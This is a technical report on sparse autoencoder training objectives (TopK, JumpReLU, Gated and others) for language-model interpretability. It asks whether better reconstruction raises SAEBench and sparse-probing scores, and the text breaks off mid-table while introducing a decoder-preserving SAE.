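# Sparse autoencoder training objectives and their effect on external benchmark scores

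## What do sparse autoencoders optimise, and what do benchmarks measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Their training uses no labels or human judgement. It optimises only how accurately the SAE reproduces the larger network's activity and how few parts it uses at a time. Researchers also want each part to match one concept, and they check for this afterwards with benchmarks that played no role in training. Many papers propose new training objectives, but a better value of an objective's own loss does not guarantee better benchmark scores.

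### Activations, superposition and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. This vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE papers use. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

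The simplest way to read an activation, one entry at a time, mostly fails because many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several seemingly unrelated concepts (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). The superposition hypothesis would explain this. It holds that a model whose activations have n dimensions stores far more than n concepts, each as a direction in the space. That many directions cannot all lie at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but the interference stays tolerable because only a few concepts are active on any one input. If the hypothesis is right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list, and an SAE is an attempt to recover that list. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that the method's value does not depend on the hypothesis, since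 a faithful and readable decomposition would be useful even if the model represented some of its computation in another way.

Some papers use "feature" for whatever an SAE has learned, and others use it for whatever the model uses. To avoid confusion, this report uses "feature" for a direction or variable that the model itself uses, and "latent" for one unit of the SAE. A latent may match a feature, a fragment of one, or nothing in particular, and the training loss has no term that distinguishes these cases.

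### The standard loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function, which gives a long vector h of latent values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns h back into an approximation of x. Each latent has its own column in the decoder matrix, called its decoder direction, and the output is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by the latent's value, plus a bias. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as

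$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Their own SAEs have roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active ones per token. The standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values, multiplied by a coefficient λ. A larger λ favours a smaller sum over a more accurate copy.

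Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. They use the L1 norm instead, which penalises the size of the latents as well as their number. For example, if an SAE has a single latent f whose correct value is 1, and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f. This is smallest at f = 1/2, so the SAE learns half the true value even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. Researchers call this bias shrinkage.

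Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the output unchanged. The usual fix is to constrain each decoder direction to length one. Another is to multiply each latent by the length of its decoder direction before summing the penalty.

### Measures of sparsity and reconstruction

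L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a low L0 means a sparse SAE. Every other measure needs to be interpreted alongside L0, because an SAE that is allowed to activate more latents per token can reconstruct the activation more closely.

The raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so papers normalise it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. This gives the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE no better than the baseline. Explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the SAE captures, is one minus the NMSE under this normalisation, so an NMSE of 0.2 corresponds to an explained variance of 80%.

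Loss recovered measures what the copy does to the model's behaviour. The researcher runs the language model three times: untouched, with the SAE's output in place of the activation, and with zeros in its place. Each run yields an average next-token prediction loss, and the score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

with H* for the SAE run, H₀ for the zeros and H_orig for the untouched model. It comes to 1 if the SAE does no damage and 0 if it does as much damage as zeros. The scale flatters the SAE, though. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2.5, zeros raise it to 12.5 and the SAE raises it to 3.0. The score is then 0.95, although a rise of half a unit is serious damage to a language model. Gao and colleagues object to the measure on these grounds and prefer to ask how much training compute a model with the damaged loss would have needed.

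An SAE can score well on any of these measures even if its latents don't mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reach perfect reconstruction at the lowest possible L0 without explaining anything, by assigning a separate latent to every possible activation.

### How the variants impose sparsity

Most of the well-known successors to the standard SAE respond to the defects of the L1 penalty.

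TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. The main loss is squared error with no L1 term, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. A small auxiliary loss trains dead latents, which have stopped firing, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, however much information the token carries. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. With their batch size of 4,096 and k = 32, that makes 131,072 active latents per batch, and a single token may receive one or eighty of them. At inference, this rule would make a token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch, so a BatchTopK SAE applies one global threshold instead. Bussmann and colleagues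 estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over a number of batches. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the method the same way.

In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combine this activation function with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0), which removes the cause of shrinkage. L0 has no useful gradient with respect to the threshold, so they use a straight-through estimator, an artificial gradient that is nonzero only when a latent's value before thresholding is close to the threshold. They prove that this gradient, averaged over a batch, estimates the true gradient of the expected loss. Researchers still cannot set L0 directly and must search for a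 penalty coefficient λ that produces the L0 they want. To cover L0 values from 16 to 64, Bussmann and colleagues used λ between 0.0008 and 0.004 on GPT-2 Small, and between 0.001 and 0.02 on Gemma-2-2B.

Gated SAEs, proposed earlier by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, use one encoder path, the gate, to determine which latents are on and a second path to estimate how large they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes. Because the gate's on/off step blocks gradients, the loss needs another term that trains the gate's own values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The two paths share most of their weights, which makes a gated encoder mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

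| Variant | Rule for which latents stay on | Addition to squared error in the loss | Control over L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive value | L1 penalty | search over λ |
| TopK | k largest per token | auxiliary term for dead latents | direct |
| BatchTopK | n × k largest per batch, then a global threshold | auxiliary term for dead latents | direct, on average |
| JumpReLU | values above a learned threshold per latent | L0 penalty | search over λ |
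| Gated | latents with an open gate | L1 penalty on the gate, plus a second reconstruction term | search over λ |

No variant in the table differs from the ReLU SAE in its loss alone. Karvonen and colleagues sort proposed variants into changes of network structure (Gated), activation function (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU) and loss function (Matryoshka SAEs, which add reconstruction errors for nested subsets of the latents, and a few others). These categories are useful, but they overlap. JumpReLU and TopK are both classed as new activation functions, but JumpReLU also introduces a new penalty and TopK removes the penalty. The activation function can even be rewritten as part of the objective. *Priors in Time* (2025) does this for BatchTopK, which it formulates as minimising squared error subject to a fixed average number of active latents. It therefore makes sense to count a hard sparsity constraint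 as part of the training objective, along with the loss.

An SAE's activation function stays in place after training and determines which activations a benchmark measures. Two SAEs could learn identical directions and still score differently because one lets through faint false activations that the other cuts off. When a paper attributes a gain over the ReLU SAE to a new objective, the gain may come from better directions or from an activation function that removes more false activations, and the two can't be distinguished from the comparison alone.

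Some papers make it easier to separate the effect of the loss from that of the activation function. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it compares. The Matryoshka SAEs in the SAEBench suite are also built on BatchTopK, so the natural control is the plain BatchTopK SAE rather than the ReLU one. Karvonen and colleagues list the Feature-Aligned SAE as a change of loss function, but *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies it only with TopK and a decoder that reuses the encoder's weights. A comparison with a standard ReLU SAE would therefore change the loss, activation function and weight sharing at once. Differences in L0 can also affect comparisons. Bussmann and colleagues complain that earlier JumpReLU comparisons took whichever SAEs came closest to the target sparsity, and so compared SAEs with noticeably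 different L0.

### What each SAEBench evaluation computes

SAEBench is the standard public suite of SAE evaluations. Karvonen and colleagues released its full version in March 2025 with eight metrics. One is loss recovered, which is close to what training already optimises. The other seven test for properties that the standard loss has no term for. A second form of sparse probing was added later.

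Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can detect a labelled concept. One task, for example, is to tell whether a short biography describes a nurse. The evaluation runs the text through the SAE, averages each latent's activation over the tokens, and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between biographies of nurses and the rest. It then trains a logistic regression probe on those k latents and reports its accuracy on held-out biographies. The suite has 35 such yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which also cover the language of a document, the programming language of a file, product reviews and news topics. The main results use k = 1, the strictest setting, in which the probe uses a single latent.

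The later version, sae-probes, applies the same logic to a far wider range of tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, several of them meant to be hard. One task is to tell from an athlete's name whether their sport is basketball (yes for Jimmy Butler, no for Steve Balboni), and another is to tell whether a headline ran on the front page. The classifier uses the latents at the last token only, whereas SAEBench's original probing averages them over the text. It also has its own L1 penalty, with the strength set by cross-validation.

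Automated interpretation, or autointerp, tests whether a short description predicts when a latent activates. A language model writes the description, for instance "mentions of living rooms", from passages that activate the latent. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of fourteen unlabelled passages activate the latent. Ten of these passages are drawn at random and four are known to activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that answered "no" for every passage would already score about 71% (ten of fourteen).

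RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether editing the latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. A typical task is to make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, while still outputting French as the language spoken there. The evaluation encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. The score is the average of how often the targeted attribute changes as intended (cause) and how often the other attributes stay the same (isolation). The test set covers cities and Nobel laureates.

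The absorption evaluation looks for one specific fault. In the web post that launched a beta version of SAEBench, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the example of an SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can save an active latent by folding the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general one silent on that word. The general latent then looks like a detector for initial S but has arbitrary holes. To measure this, the evaluation trains a probe on the model's activations for each initial letter and treats the probe's direction as the true one. It finds the SAE's main latents for the letter, and on each word that the probe gets right it computes

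$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

where a latent's contribution is its value times the overlap of its decoder direction with the probe's. If the main latents contribute 1 and others contribute 3, the word scores 0.75. Words on which the main latents fully account for the letter score 0. Karvonen and colleagues report one minus the average, so that higher is better.

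Spurious correlation removal (SCR) first trains a classifier to separate professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so the classifier picks up gender along with profession. It then finds the latents most closely tied to gender, sets them to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that zeroing these latents achieves. If accuracy on the balanced set rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and a classifier trained on profession alone would reach 0.90, the score is 0.5. The number of zeroed latents is adjustable, and Karvonen and colleagues use 20 for their main results.

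Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and needs no built-in bias. One task has a separate probe for each of five professions: accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. The evaluation deletes the latents most relevant to dentists, for example, and measures how much the accuracy of each probe drops. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) summarises the score as the accuracy drop on the targeted probe minus the average drop on the others. If accuracy drops by 0.20 on the dentist probe and by an average of 0.03 on the others, the score is 0.17. An SAE scores higher when it stores each profession in its own latents than when it spreads the professions over shared ones.

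The unlearning benchmark tests whether changing selected latents can make a model fail multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology (the WMDP-bio set) while it still answers questions on unrelated subjects, such as US high-school history. The evaluation selects latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to a large negative value whenever they activate. It tries sixteen combinations of settings, discards any that lower accuracy on the unrelated questions below 99%, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among the rest.

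These evaluations use different parts of an SAE, which limits how a given objective could affect each score. Autointerp and both forms of sparse probing read only the encoder's output, so an objective that improved the decoder directions but left the latent values unchanged could not change their scores. RAVEL, SCR, TPP and the unlearning evaluation edit latents and pass the result through the decoder. SCR and TPP add the SAE's original reconstruction error back after the edit, so that their scores reflect only the edit. RAVEL does not add the error back, so better reconstruction can directly improve its score.

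### What counts as transfer

Transfer is a rise in an external score caused by changing the training objective while holding everything else fixed. A score is external if the objective did not optimise it, so whether a score is external depends on the objective as well as the benchmark. For example, if an SAE's loss penalised absorption directly, the absorption score would measure whether the training had worked, and only the other scores would be external.

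To establish transfer, a researcher has to measure three things separately. The first is whether the objective achieved its direct aim. Suppose a new loss penalises overlap between decoder directions, in the hope that latents will then represent more distinct concepts. If the overlap did not fall, flat benchmark scores can't be used to judge the idea, because the loss did not have its intended effect.

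A penalty of this kind may worsen reconstruction or change L0, the number of latents that fire, and either change could move a benchmark score by itself. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines, because many of their evaluations vary strongly with L0. If the new SAE is tested at only one L0 and the baseline has a different L0, a gain may only show that the new SAE has a sparsity that the benchmark favours.

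The last measurement is the external score, which should be compared between two SAEs with the same initial weights, data order, size and training budget. They should also share an activation function, unless that is the change being tested. If the overlap falls, reconstruction and L0 hold steady, and the sparse probing score rises by more than its noise, the penalty's benefit has transferred to sparse probing. The penalty might still not have improved RAVEL or SCR scores, so any claim of transfer has to be about a specific score.

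## Has better reconstruction brought higher benchmark scores?

Most SAE designs since 2024 aim to reduce reconstruction error at the same L0, and they have succeeded. Their results on external benchmarks are much weaker. Nearly all of them beat the original ReLU SAE on several SAEBench evaluations, but their benchmark scores barely differ from one another, even though their reconstruction errors clearly do.

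### Gated SAEs

The pattern goes back at least to the Gated SAE. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared Gated with ReLU SAEs on a one-layer language model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute per training step, so they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still had higher loss recovered at any given L0, at every model site tested. In typical settings, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction.

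Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a small double-blind study to check whether this also made the latents easier to understand. Five raters judged 150 latents from the Pythia SAEs, and seven judged 192 from the Gemma SAEs. The raters, who were the authors and their colleagues, saw the latents in random order and marked each as interpretable (2), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.06. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of latent are similarly interpretable. That is a fair summary, but the interval also allows for a gain of up to 0.26, about an eighth of the scale.

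Researchers still judged later designs mainly by reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues put "reconstruction fidelity" in the title of their JumpReLU paper. They trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B at a range of sparsities. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) still reports results on SAEBench's core evaluation, which covers sparsity and reconstruction. It matches the L0 of each new SAE to within 1% of that of its teacher, an existing SAE.

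### Seven designs on SAEBench

To compare designs on equal terms, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal. P-anneal starts training with the L1 penalty and gradually brings it closer to a count of active latents. They trained each kind at three widths, up to about 65,000 latents, and six target sparsities, with L0 from 20 to 640. Half of the SAEs use a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and half use a middle layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. All SAEs for a given model trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Some of the SAEs with a sparsity penalty missed their target L0, and the L0 values in the evaluation run up to about 1,000.

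The designs differ clearly in reconstruction when L0 is low. Among the 65,000-latent SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with L0 below 100, BatchTopK has the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. When L0 is between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappear, although P-anneal and ReLU still recover less.

The ranking of SAEs by reconstruction mostly doesn't carry over to the other evaluations. In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU, which had all focused primarily on reconstruction, are often difficult to tell apart on SAEBench's metrics. When two of them do differ, the one with worse reconstruction can score higher. P-anneal, for instance, consistently beats Gated on absorption, although Gated has the higher loss recovered. Matryoshka SAEs do stand out, leading on several metrics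 despite reconstructing slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK.

Sparse probing is especially poor at distinguishing one SAE from another. Karvonen and colleagues found that its scores fall within a narrow range whatever the SAE's design, width or sparsity. All the SAEs clearly beat a probe that reads individual entries of the activation, which scores 0.65, so their latents do carry something useful.

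The ReLU SAE is the main case in which reconstruction and external scores agree. It reconstructs worst, and every other design in the suite beats it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Most of those designs also changed the activation function, which alone could explain the gain. But P-anneal, which Karvonen and colleagues class as a change of loss function, also beats the ReLU SAE on all four, so a different sparsity penalty can probably help. It is less clear that better reconstruction is the reason, since P-anneal reconstructs worse than Gated and still shows less absorption.

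The ReLU SAE does about as well as the other designs on unlearning, and with 65,000 latents and L0 above 200 it has the best scores on sparse probing with a single latent. Its ranking on absorption has depended on how it was trained. In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to an improved training method for ReLU SAEs, and the new ones had the most absorption of any design. They believe the earlier result came from a large share of dead latents.

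The SAEBench paper presents these results as plots. For a sense of the size of the differences, *AbsTopK* (2025) prints SAEBench scores for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on several models, including two layers of Gemma-2-2B. Higher is better in every row:

| Evaluation | TopK, layer 12 | JumpReLU, layer 12 | TopK, layer 14 | JumpReLU, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
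| Absorption | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SCR | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| TPP | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Sparse probing | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

At layer 12, JumpReLU and TopK scores differ by at most 0.02. At layer 14, the largest gap is 0.05, on unlearning. JumpReLU scores higher on five of the six evaluations at each layer, but in SAEBench's own suite, TopK reconstructs better than JumpReLU at low L0. The two sets of SAEs differ, so these results don't prove that the ranking reverses between reconstruction and benchmark scores, but the table contains no evidence that better reconstruction brings higher scores.

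The design that *AbsTopK* proposes does somewhat better. It keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, so a latent can be negative as well as positive. At layer 12 it scores 0.03 to 0.07 above TopK on five evaluations and 0.03 below it on absorption. But allowing negative values changes what a single latent can represent, so the gains can't be credited to reconstruction alone.

All of these comparisons also depend on L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), for example, finds that JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behave similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU does much better on sparse probing at high L0.

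### Better reconstruction from wider SAEs

Giving an SAE more latents can also make its reconstructions more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered and autointerp scores generally rise as width increases from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption gets worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR falls in most designs.

Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500 and found that designs other than Matryoshka generally still did worse on SCR at the larger width. They ran this check because zeroing 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of a large SAE than of a small one, which could have explained the original SCR result. They saw a similar pattern in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, at widths of up to a million latents. Scores for loss recovered and autointerp improved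 with width, while scores for absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

Within a single design, reconstruction and some external scores can move in opposite directions as width changes. A researcher who chose the width by reconstruction error alone would end up with more absorption. But width is not part of the training objective, so these results don't test whether reconstruction gains from a change in objective also raise external scores.

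### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing, a task that people already care about. Probes are classifiers trained on a model's activations, and researchers use them to detect safety-relevant properties of the model's internal state, among other things. If latents match the concepts that a model uses, a probe should be easier to train on a few latents than on thousands of raw activation entries. The advantage should be greatest when the training data are scarce or of poor quality.

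Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on all 113 of their datasets, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best. They used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope with 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Each SAE probe used 16 or 128 latents, selected by the same rule as in SAEBench's sparse probing. For comparison, they applied five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They scored every probe by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

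With this many SAE probes, one may beat the baselines on a given dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guard against this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they choose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and record its AUC on separate test data. They do this once with the five baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test AUCs is what a practitioner would gain by having SAEs available. Suppose the chosen baseline scores 0.90 on the test data, but an SAE probe beats it on the validation data. They then choose the SAE probe, which scores 0.89 on the test data, so adding the SAE probes lowers the test AUC on that dataset by 0.01.

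With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activation and a probe with plenty of training data leaves little room for improvement. They therefore made the task harder in four ways.

- **Scarce data.** They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
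- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupts the validation data, so they dropped the quiver and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.
- **Covariate shift.** They tested probes on text that differed from the training text, for example by translating it or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. This covered eight datasets, again with one SAE probe against logistic regression.

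SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of the four settings, even though the quiver method selected them for up to 40 datasets in some settings. Under covariate shift, they often generalised worse than logistic regression. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French, the latent's AUC dropped to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

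The results were much the same on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with TopK SAEs from a different public collection, though that replication did not include covariate shift.

#### Reading the whole text

An earlier Anthropic report had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why their results differed. Anthropic used a single dataset, which may have happened to favour SAE probes. It also took each latent's maximum over all tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Their SAE probes had beaten last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they tried the maximum on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat those baselines on 19.6%.

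The baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues next built a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token and then classifies the weighted combination of activations. When they used validation data to choose between last-token and whole-text methods for both the SAE probes and the baselines, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, less than half of what it had been against the weaker baselines.

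#### Finding faults in datasets

The most encouraging results were about the quality of the datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the official label on 25% of them. On those mislabelled sentences, the single latent did considerably better than logistic regression. The SAE revealed the bad labels first, but it was not necessary, because logistic regression could also reveal them.

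### Newer designs against older ones

Kantamneni and colleagues separately tested whether one training objective is better than another, comparing eight designs from the original ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. The previous section's comparisons with non-SAE methods don't answer this, because newer SAEs could steadily improve on older ones and still lose to logistic regression. The test used the SAEs with 16,000 latents that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each design, Kantamneni and colleagues averaged the AUC over all datasets at each L0, then kept the L0 with the highest average.

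Probes with 16 latents did slightly better on newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the spread of the data was considerably larger than the improvement. Probes may also have improved slightly in the harder regimes, but results varied widely between datasets.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a web post about the paper, the two lead authors, signing as Subhash and Josh, wrote that newer SAEs reconstruct better at a fixed sparsity, but that this does not seem to have improved sparse probing in difficult conditions. They would like to see SAEs trained with losses that directly reward useful or interpretable latents, even if reconstruction gets slightly worse.

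The test behind this lesson is weaker than it looks because a design's release date is a poor proxy for how well it reconstructs. The two most recent designs on the list, P-anneal and Matryoshka, rank sixth and fifth of seven for reconstruction in SAEBench's low-L0 comparison. Probing scores could therefore stay flat over time even if they are related to reconstruction.

The other problem is that the test compares each design at its own best L0, while the advance in reconstruction is at a fixed L0. On Gemma-2-9B, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 make better probes. If the same holds on Gemma-2-2B, the test mostly compares SAEs at high L0, where, according to SAEBench, most designs reconstruct about equally well, so similar probing scores would be unsurprising. The evidence from SAEBench does not have this weakness, because Karvonen and colleagues plot the designs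 across the full range of L0.

### Could a perfect SAE fail the test?

A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh raised a more basic objection, doubting that even an ideal SAE would do well on these probing tasks. Such an SAE would find every feature that a model represents at some layer, reconstruct the activation without error and have a clear meaning for each latent. It would be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its outputs.

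One reason is that the evaluation uses the same layer for every task. That layer was the best on average for the baselines, but for many individual tasks the model may not represent the relevant concept there as a direction. Even an ideal SAE would then have no latent for that concept, while a probe on raw activations could still combine many weakly related features. For some tasks, such as whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first, the model may have no such direction at any layer. Some concepts may also consist of so many features that a probe restricted to a few latents can't capture them, however good the SAE is.

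In reply, one respondent agreed that the results are not very important for someone who only wants SAEs for discovering unknown features. But the respondent had hoped that SAEs would be more broadly useful, and counted the results as evidence against that. A fix proposed in the same discussion was to let every method in the quiver choose among several layers. The respondent would be surprised if this made a big difference, but called it a "fair point" that a fixed layer somewhat favours ordinary probes.

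Kantamneni and colleagues partly accept the objection. They write that even a basis of the model's "true" representations might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing, and they suggest repeating the work on toy models whose features are known.

As a defence of SAEs against logistic regression, the objection seems right to me in principle and untested in practice.

 

The comparison uses the same layer and tasks for all eight SAE designs, so a badly chosen layer doesn't favour any of them, but it makes the comparison less sensitive. A good SAE and a mediocre one will both do badly on a task if the layer has no suitable feature for it, and each such task pulls the designs' average scores closer together.

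### No gain, or a gain too small to see

These results may mean that improving reconstruction beyond that of the ReLU SAE does not improve external scores. The absorption results fit this interpretation best, because the ordering of P-anneal and Gated reverses there and wider SAEs do worse. If so, there is no reason to expect a design that lowers reconstruction error further to improve any other score.

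Better reconstruction may instead help by less than these tests can detect. Sparse probing scores are similar for all SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their metrics are noisy because they cover only a few labelled concepts. Chanin likewise finds that no SAEBench metric separates SAEs as cleanly as squared error does. Even the Gated SAE study's interval of 0 to 0.26 is compatible with a modest gain in interpretability.

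On either reading, better reconstruction is unlikely to have produced a large gain that the benchmarks missed. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead other designs by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, so an effect of that size from reconstruction would have shown up in those two evaluations. It is still unclear whether better reconstruction brings gains of one or two hundredths, about the size of most gaps between TopK and JumpReLU in the table above.

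## Can an objective meet its own aim without raising benchmark scores?

The decoder-preserving SAE (DPSAE), a design from July 2026, suggests that an objective can meet its own aim without raising benchmark scores. Most designs in the previous section were meant to lower reconstruction error. The DPSAE's loss also penalises changes in what a simple linear model could predict from the activation. On GPT-2 Small, this loss reduced those changes by about 11%, at the same L0 and without worsening reconstruction. In the only sparse probing test of a DPSAE, it scored no higher than an ordinary SAE.

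The DPSAE's developer separately measured whether the objective achieved its direct aim, its side effects on reconstruction and L0, and its external scores. The accompanying theory helps explain how an objective can achieve its aim without changing a benchmark score.

The "decoder" in the name is a model fitted afterwards to predict a property of the text from the activations, not the SAE's own decoder. "Readout" is a less confusing word for it.

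### Ridge readouts

A linear readout multiplies each entry of a token's activation by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is its prediction of some property, such as whether the token comes from a French text (1) or not (0). Ridge regression is a standard way to choose the weights. Suppose the activations of n tokens form the rows of a matrix X, and the true values of the property form a vector y. Ridge regression finds the weights w that minimise

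$$\frac{1}{n}\|y - Xw\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the weights small, and λ sets how much that matters.

The best weights have an exact formula, and so do the resulting predictions. They are equal to K_X y, where

$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

The matrix K_X, called the prediction operator, depends on the activations but not on the target y, so it gives the ridge predictions for every target on these tokens. If an SAE's reconstruction has the same prediction operator as the original activations, a readout fitted to the reconstruction makes the same predictions as one fitted to the originals.

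Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, use such matrices to compare two neural systems, for example two networks that see the same images. They imagine fitting a readout to each system for the same target, and ask how far the two sets of predictions differ on average over many random targets. If the targets' entries are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the average squared difference is

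$$\|K_X - K_Y\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared entries of K_X − K_Y. Harvey and colleagues also show that several popular measures of similarity between networks amount to this kind of average agreement between readouts.

The DPSAE includes the same quantity in its training loss. The second system is now the SAE's reconstruction X̂, and the distance between K_X and K_X̂ is the readout distortion.

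### Two reconstructions with the same error

An extra loss term would be pointless if squared error and L0 already determined the readout distortion. A small example shows that they don't.

In an example with two tokens and two activation entries per token, X is the identity matrix, so the first token is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). With λ = 0.5, nλ is 1. When the activation matrix is diagonal, each diagonal entry t becomes t²/(t² + 1) in the prediction operator, so an entry of 1 becomes 0.5 and an entry of 1.5 becomes 0.692.

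Suppose one SAE reconstructs X as diag(1.5, 1) and another reconstructs it as diag(1, 1.5). Each needs only one active latent per token, so both have an L0 of 1, and both have a squared error of 0.5², or 0.25. But for the target y = (1, 0), the readout on the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first token, the readout on the first reconstruction predicts 0.692, and the readout on the second predicts 0.5. For y = (0, 1), the readout on the first reconstruction predicts 0.5 for the second token, and the readout on the second reconstruction predicts 0.692.

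| Reconstruction | Squared error | Distortion, first target | Distortion, second target | Total distortion |
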